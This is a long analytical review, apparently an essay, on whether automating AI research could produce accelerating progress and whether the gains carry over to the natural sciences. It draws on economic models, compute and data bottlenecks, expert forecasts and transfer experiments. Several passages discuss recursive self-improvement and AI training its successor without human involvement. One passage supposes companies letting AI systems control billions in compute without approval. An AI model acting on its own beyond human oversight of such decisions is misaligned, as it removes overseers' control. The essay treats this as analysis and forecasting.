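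This probably overstates how quickly AI takes over real research. In the model, AI can do every task shorter than some length, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments and still did poor research. Anthropic's figures also suggest slower progress. The share of research and development work that people did themselves or supervised closely fell from 99% to 74% between March and August 2026. If that pace continued and Tadepalli's other inputs were right, the return for capability would be about 0.96 instead of 3.45. Five months of data from one company are weak evidence, and AI may be able to do tasks that Anthropic hasn't yet handed over. Still, capability may not be as far above the threshold as Tadepalli thinks.

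To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn randomly from plausible ranges. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the figure depends on the chosen ranges and on past data. The speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, none led to acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could therefore settle much of the question by publishing how quickly the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability has fallen.

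### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration now. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

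They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across past models, tripling training compute has raised the score by about 7 points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

If the return to research is 1, the next tripling of efficiency takes three times as much research effort. The 7 points gained from the last tripling must therefore be enough to triple research effort. That is about 15% per point, with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

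To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of roughly 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). At 15% per point, the staff would now be about 12 times as productive.

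Several of the inputs to this comparison are doubtful, although the gap between 9% and 15% looks large. Staff reported the fourfold gain when using Mythos Preview, but the 16 points measure the improvement up to a different model, Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure is also probably too high. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 times would give about 6% per point, and the twofold gain in METR's survey would give about 4%. Even these figures may overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also depends on compute.

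Other weaknesses could mean the 15% threshold is too high. Using Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.9 for language models instead of 1 lowers it to about 8% per point, which Anthropic's reported gain would already exceed. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every kind of software improvement is counted. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%.

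The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably grown. If the first 10 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last 6 doubled it again, the recent gain would be about 12% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold. The calculation is therefore some evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but only weak evidence that this will last.

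Even if the threshold is crossed, the acceleration might be limited to narrow capabilities. The calculation also leaves out the extra chips a company can buy as its revenue grows, which could speed up progress further.

### Growth without an asymptote

In the accelerating case with r = 1.5, algorithmic efficiency becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, but it matters which part of the model produces it.

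The Jones equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so that every small improvement immediately helps to find the next. But it takes time to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time around this loop the generation time. He compares the loop to audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. The steps in AI research can take months.

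Suppose each round takes at least three months. There are then at most four rounds in a year, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency is still finite after any number of years, however large the gains. For efficiency to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds must fit into the time before it, so the rounds must shrink towards zero length quickly enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on shrink quickly enough, since they add up to 24 months, but rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on shrink too slowly, since their total grows without limit.

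Ord proves that there is an asymptote exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Adding the same amount of efficiency in every generation is enough if the generations shorten quickly enough. If generations have a minimum length, there is no asymptote, however large the gains are.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops are fast, such as an agent rewriting the code around a language model, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Others depend on long training runs or new hardware. Growth towards an asymptote is therefore harder to achieve than the Jones equation suggests.

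However, progress can keep accelerating without an asymptote. Suppose a company completes a round of research every three months, and the rounds improve efficiency twofold, fourfold, eightfold and so on. Efficiency would improve about a thousandfold after one year and almost 70-billion-fold after two. Real algorithms would probably reach some limit long before then, but the minimum generation time would have done little to make the process manageable.

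Ord considers a more moderate course plausible, in which progress starts at its present, roughly exponential pace. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off. The Jones equation might describe the second stage well but not the later ones.

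A measured value of r above 1 this year is evidence for acceleration, but whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on what happens at every later level of efficiency. For example, if efficiency grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, growth would keep accelerating but never reach an asymptote. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

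The choice of measure also matters. If an AI system stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Similarly, METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite without AI becoming infinitely intelligent, or even as intelligent as people in every respect.

The argument for putting AI research first doesn't need an asymptote or even continued acceleration. Ord notes that if automation made AI progress ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. That would be enough for the second premise to hold, even if the feedback loop never sustained itself.

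## What could hold the acceleration back

Historical estimates of r are weak evidence about what happens when one input to research suddenly becomes abundant while the others stay scarce. Automation would multiply research labour, but AI researchers also need data, time, chips for experiments and good judgement about what to try. A shortage of any of these undermines the second premise if it keeps the acceleration well below about tenfold.

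### Compute for experiments

If a company gets a hundred times as many researchers and no new chips, each researcher has a hundredth as much compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Researchers who are short of chips can plan more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and drop weak ideas early, but at some point they have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works.

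Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A standard formula combines compute K and labour L into total research effort R. With equal weights, it is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and only L grows. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and R = 2/(1 + 1/L), which never exceeds 2, so even unlimited AI labour would at most double research effort. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L), and a hundredfold increase in labour gives ten times the effort.

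| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 7 | 16 | About 300 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | 330 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the dividing line for an explosion on fixed compute is an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between compute and research labor. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then cause an explosion without any AI researchers. The second premise, however, depends more on how high the ceiling is than on whether there is one. A σ of 0.5 would rule out a tenfold acceleration, while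 a σ of 0.89 would not.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected each company's headcount, wages, chip prices and research compute for each year, which gave them 27 observations. They then fitted the equation

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant.

The slope was 2.58, which means that companies readily replace labour with compute and presumably could do the reverse. But this version assumes that a unit of compute remains equally useful for research over time. If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that counts near-full-size experiments instead of units of compute, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative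 values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond strongly by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Then σ is 2. Now suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 1,000-fold over the same period. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and companies can run only a tenth as many per employee. If we count experiments instead of compute, the price rose 100-fold while the quantity fell only tenfold, so σ is 0.5.

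The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the version based on experiments, because it forces the number of full-size experiments to stay constant. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The high estimate also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

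A better test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest both this and the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

AI agents that do research also need the same chips as their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour valuable, but a chip running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time.

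Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This growth relieves the shortage as long as it continues, but it may not continue, because power, money and public tolerance are limited. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

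Compute may also limit progress if better algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made language model training more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. After adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

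Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain.

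The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the exact figures could be sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. Their total of 3,360-fold is also well short of 22,000-fold. The study leaves out the gains since 2023 from reinforcement learning, which may or may not depend on scale in the same way.

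If the result is broadly right, some of the progress credited to researchers came from applying a few good ideas with ever more compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips would lose that part of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as training efficiency growing 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold for the largest models. If research effort triples each year, the 1.5-fold figure implies an r of only 0.37. That is too low for a leading AI company, since even a fixed stock of chips would be enormous, but it shows how much estimates of r depend on scale.

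In the most extreme case, which Cunningham and colleagues describe with a simple formula, capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they achieve nothing until the company gets more compute. Even brilliant automated researchers would be stuck.

However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. Nobody had much reason to look for the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that academic researchers, who can't afford large runs, do make progress with small ones. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could concentrate on using it better. This is a reasonable reply, but there is no evidence yet of how much progress they would make.

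### Data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that "algorithmic progress" usually includes improvements in data as well as in algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data is the larger part. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the tasks models are tested on. He admits that he has no detailed evidence. To test this, he proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

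Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models tested were tiny, and small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity for anything else. The test also understates the value of model research, much of which went into making very large training runs possible.

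Whether data would hold back automated researchers depends on where the improvements come from. Most of the datasets in the test are different selections from the same collection of web pages. AI can easily make such selections by filtering the text in many ways, training a small model on each version and keeping the best. But the web is finite, and the gains from filtering it again are limited.

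AI companies have also paid doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and solutions. Millidge estimates that two of the main suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars. Automating AI research doesn't produce more human experts, so it can't make this source of data grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could instead help design the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This should work best where a computer can check the answers, as in much of AI research. The limited supply of data is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that AI research will speed up than to doubt that the resulting systems will be good at everything else.

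### Waiting times and parallel work

If a full-size training run takes three months or more, a new pretraining method needs at least that long to become a new model. Suppose a company spends 13 weeks on research and then 13 weeks on training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle takes a little over 14 weeks instead of 26, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Companies can overlap the two stages, which reduces the delay for the company as a whole but not for any particular idea.

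The company could also use better algorithms to shorten the run. If efficiency has improved 13-fold, it can either train a model as good as the one it originally planned in one week or use the full 13 weeks to train a much better one.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some steps have to happen in order, however many researchers are added. In AI research, more chips let more experiments run at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each experiment finish sooner.

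Researchers also have to combine their results and avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell thinks AI systems would have large advantages in this, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But at present they are also too similar to each other. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

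Trammell's model therefore includes the technology for dividing and coordinating research, such as software that manages teams of agents. If this technology improves at least as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions about explosions still apply. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the algorithms improve, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only quickly enough for steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, and progress then stays at the new rate.

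Nobody has measured how quickly coordination improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. The experiment would show at what group size extra agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination software raises that size.

### Research judgement

Work that only people can do limits the acceleration much as slow experiments do. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% as slowly as before, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If people do 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which an explosion happens despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. That model includes progress in hardware as well as software. There is little evidence about which tasks will remain difficult.

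Deciding what to work on is the most likely bottleneck. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) that AI will become central to AI research without causing a rapid takeoff. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because more of the effort is wasted as companies add agents and compute.

Lambert's main reason is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, but leading researchers have to make many changes work together without damaging any of the model's other abilities. He says that in the training that follows pretraining, more than 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance. He also remembers that automated searches for better network designs caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked. That comparison is weak because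 those searches could only adjust settings that people had chosen, whereas language models can read papers, write code and propose new experiments.

Lambert also doubts that researchers can use very large numbers of agents. One person can get a lot out of three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August 2026 was too low to test his prediction. Agents can also assign tasks to other agents, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem. He has no measurements to support this.

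Like Ball, Lambert expects people to keep deciding which projects get the most compute, because they are unlikely to let AI systems spend billions of dollars without approval. This is a choice rather than a technical limit, so a company under enough pressure from competitors could let AI systems make these decisions.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) agrees that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas but thinks it may not need to, since most progress comes from routine engineering. AI could therefore keep improving itself, though more slowly than it would with original ideas. Lambert and Clark could both be right, but about different periods. AI might speed up development of today's kind of model for several years, and progress might then stall because the next advance needs an idea AI can't produce.

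### Growth spurts and the cost of checking

AI is likely to be much better at improving some parts of model development than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A is given by

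1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces total compute from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold improvement. Making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. At first, a 1% gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold improvement the same gain adds only 0.09%. Someone who measured progress early could easily conclude, wrongly, that an explosion had begun.

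A spurt can also end because a process is already close to its limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. Progress may accelerate again when AI learns to improve another process. Spurts in quick succession would look much like continuous acceleration, so the length of the pauses between them matters.

Spurts are most likely where checking a result takes little time and compute. An agent that speeds up a piece of code can time the new version within seconds. A new network design takes much more compute to check, because its advantage may appear only in a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making existing models cheaper to run than with inventing new designs.

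Even checks that seem easy to run can mislead. Weco found that code that looked fast in isolated tests was not fast in real training. Other checks need people. In METR's test with the small language model, the project's maintainer had to judge whether the agents' changes were good enough to adopt. People who worked on the same project estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

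As ideas take less effort to produce, checking them takes up more of the total effort. Suppose AI proposes 100 changes, five of which are real improvements, and a quick test gives the right answer 90% of the time. On average, the test approves 4.5 of the good changes and 9.5 of the bad ones. About two thirds of the approved changes are therefore useless or harmful, and the company must spend more compute to find out which. If the AI proposes ten times as many changes of the same quality, this extra checking also grows tenfold. Research judgement matters so much partly because better proposals reduce the checking needed.

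### What informed people expect

Researchers disagree about how serious these bottlenecks are. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what this would look like, whether the path was clear and what might stand in the way, but did not ask for probabilities. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

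Compute came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

In interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the recent progress, but they also have a financial interest in it, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. The interviewers invited 182 people and some participants recommended others, so the sample was not random. The interviews took place before the large advances of 2026.

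METR (2025) ran a pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. It asked them for the probability that effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace.

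The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Both groups therefore thought a tripling was unlikely even with very good automated researchers. They may have taken bottlenecks seriously, but the deadline also matters. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027, so an acceleration that began in 2028 would count only if it were fast enough to make up for the slower months before it. The groups were also tiny, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

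Clark, who works at Anthropic, gave a much higher number in May 2026, but for a different event. He estimated about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028, a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. His estimate for 2027 was 30%, because he thinks AI research needs some creativity that AI has not yet clearly shown. If no model can do this by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental flaw.

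Clark's forecast is compatible with METR's results, because a model could train its successor without human help and still take as long as people do, or spend most of that time waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but these don't show how much faster progress would be either.

In the newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts about a tripling of progress in 2025, but were now more optimistic about coding. The questions were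 different and the participants probably were too, so the change doesn't show that anyone became more confident about an acceleration.

Such forecasts have been too cautious before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three well-known benchmarks. This is a good reason to expect AI to become an able researcher sooner than the median forecast, but a weaker reason to expect a rapid acceleration afterwards. The benchmarks measured what AI can do, not how much a shortage of chips, data or time would slow its progress.

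## Whether gains in AI research carry over to the natural sciences

The third premise is that faster AI research would give scientists better tools. This isn't guaranteed, because improving an algorithm takes only some of the abilities that science needs. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities narrow if they help to improve algorithms, and broad if they are useful in the wider economy. In their model, better algorithms improve both, but only narrow abilities help to find the next algorithm. AI research could therefore keep accelerating while AI became hardly more useful to a biologist.

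Accelerating algorithmic progress also accelerates broad capabilities only if the capability gain from each doubling of algorithmic efficiency shrinks more slowly than the time each doubling takes. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and adds 10 points to a score for scientific ability, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one. If each doubling also adds 5% fewer points than the previous one, scientific ability improves about 1.6 times as fast during the tenth doubling as during the first. If each adds 20% fewer points, scientific ability improves only about a third as fast during the tenth doubling, even though algorithms are improving 2.6 times as fast. With that 20% decline, the total gain could never exceed 50 points, however many doublings occurred.

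This condition is stricter than the premise. Scientists would still get those 50 points sooner than without automated research, and they might matter a lot. But if most of the gain comes from the first few doublings, there is little reason to wait for the later ones.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the gain per doubling hasn't been shrinking. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have kept rising by about the same amount with each tripling of training compute. But the index uses tests with known answers, so it could easily miss a slowdown in abilities that nobody has a good test for. Cunningham and colleagues still think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving old puzzles in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry while messier fields move slowly.

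### Training on mathematics, testing on science

AI researchers and biologists both write code, use statistics and design experiments that change one thing at a time. If AI gets better at these skills through AI research, the natural sciences should benefit too. The closest experimental evidence comes from training language models on mathematics or programming and then testing them on science. Mathematics problems are only roughly similar to AI research, but results in both can be checked quickly and automatically.

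Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and another by imitating solutions written by a stronger model.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
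| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the science score by 15 percentage points, although the training included no science problems. The medical score rose by less than 3 points, perhaps because those questions depend more on knowing facts. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, and most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects.

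The result also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems from Huan's study. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. In a sample of 240 questions, Qwen3 used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of its answers after training used a strategy absent from 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Training on mathematics helps a model in another subject if the strategies it rewards also work there, and hurts if it suppresses strategies that subject needs. For example, a model that has learned to calculate immediately might do worse on a question where it should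 first consider whether the sample is contaminated.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points on the kinds of task the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. The researchers then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with medical, legal and financial questions. Training on such knowledge-heavy subjects did help with mathematics and code. If the same were true of leading models, even a company that cared only about AI research would have a reason to train on science early.

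Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained models on six kinds of problem, separately and together. Performance on science, mathematics and code improved after training on other subjects, while performance on logic puzzles and questions about tables improved mainly after direct training on them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data included so much science, mathematics and code that training on any kind of reasoning helped the models use that material. Training on other subjects helped little with the hardest tasks in every area.

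If this explanation is right, gains in AI research carry over least where scientists need them most. The training text contains the answer to a textbook question about enzymes, at least in pieces, but a researcher who wants to know why an enzyme has stopped working in a particular cell line may need facts that nobody has written down.

Training on a mixture of all six kinds of problem worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. The mixture required six times as many problems in total, but learning science did not noticeably harm the model's mathematics or code. This weakens the case for training in sequence, because a company with enough good problems can include science from the start.

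Good problems are harder to find in science, however. Cheng, Hao and colleagues began with 232,000 science questions and kept 3,600 after removing duplicates, unsuitable questions and ones that were too easy or unreliable. In mathematics they kept 54,400 out of about 162,000. Fixed rules could check the mathematics answers, but the science answers were too varied, so the researchers used a small language model to judge them. Because its judgements were less reliable, they filtered the science questions more strictly.

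Some training methods seem to suit science better. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to run code while solving mathematics problems and then also did better on physics and biology questions, which supports the idea that coding is a skill these fields share. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes training on technical questions, with a model grading each answer against a list of criteria. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 24% to 32%, while that on a set of mathematics problems rose by less than 3 points. But GPQA questions have four choices, so the model had been doing no better than guessing, and the gain amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 198.

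Other studies suggest that models need training specific to science. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and Imperial College London, found that even leading models with strong general reasoning struggled with scientific argument, which involves identifying claims, weighing evidence and replying to objections. After training specifically for this, small models did about as well as much larger ones, or better. *CrossTrace* (2026) describes an earlier project, MegaScience, in which models trained on 1.25 million examples from seven sciences did significantly better than comparable general-purpose models. The largest models benefited most.

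Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models may transfer skills more easily. The experiments also measured answers to set questions, whereas a scientist has to choose the question and decide when the evidence is good enough.

### Cheaper and larger models

Better algorithms can help science by making models cheaper to run, even if the models learn nothing new. *From AGI to ASI* cites two estimates of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen since 2023. One is fivefold to tenfold a year, and the other, averaged over tests of reasoning, mathematics and science, is 13-fold a year. AI research accounts for only part of the fall, because better chips and competition between companies also lowered prices.

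How much a scientist gains from cheaper AI depends on what else the work costs. Suppose a cell biologist spends $1,000 on AI and $20,000 on staff, materials and instruments. Cutting the price of AI 13-fold lowers the total by only about 4%. A theorist whose only expense is AI would save 92%, or could try 13 times as many approaches for the same money. But extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked, and in biology that may take another experiment.

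A company can also use its savings to train a larger model on a wider range of material. This is probably the strongest reason to expect gains in science, since a better general model tends to be better at most things. GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA when the test appeared in late 2023. By the end of 2025, according to Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 93% on its hardest subset. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% at that time on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), for which experts regraded models' answers, found that the leading physics benchmarks left models almost no room to improve and that their grading had serious faults. A work it cites estimates that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in another well-known test, Humanity's Last Exam, are probably wrong.

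Science scores have therefore at least kept up with coding scores. This doesn't prove that gains in one caused gains in the other, because companies also train their models on science problems, many of them written by paid experts. The tests also differ in difficulty, so a higher percentage on one doesn't mean that a model is better at that subject.

Test scores are also weak evidence of research ability. Models with near-perfect results on science exams still have trouble with parts of AI research, where they have had far more practice. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models usually beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solve complicated debugging problems. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If skill at optimisation doesn't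 reliably carry over to debugging within AI research, we shouldn't expect it to carry over easily to diagnosing a failed experiment in a wet laboratory.

### Does success depend on the subject or on the checking?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the six months before the announcement. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a famous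 set that includes Navier–Stokes and Riemann, would be solved by the end of the year.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. By contrast, Williams reports that mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier.

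Lean was also important to the work on Navier–Stokes. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI put its entire result into Lean, and a rival mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, held back one of his results because Lean had not finished verifying it.

These successes might mean that AI is good at mathematics in particular, or that it is good at whatever a computer can check. In the first case, chemistry may have to wait for its own breakthroughs, but in the second, the parts of chemistry with quick and reliable tests could advance almost as fast as mathematics.

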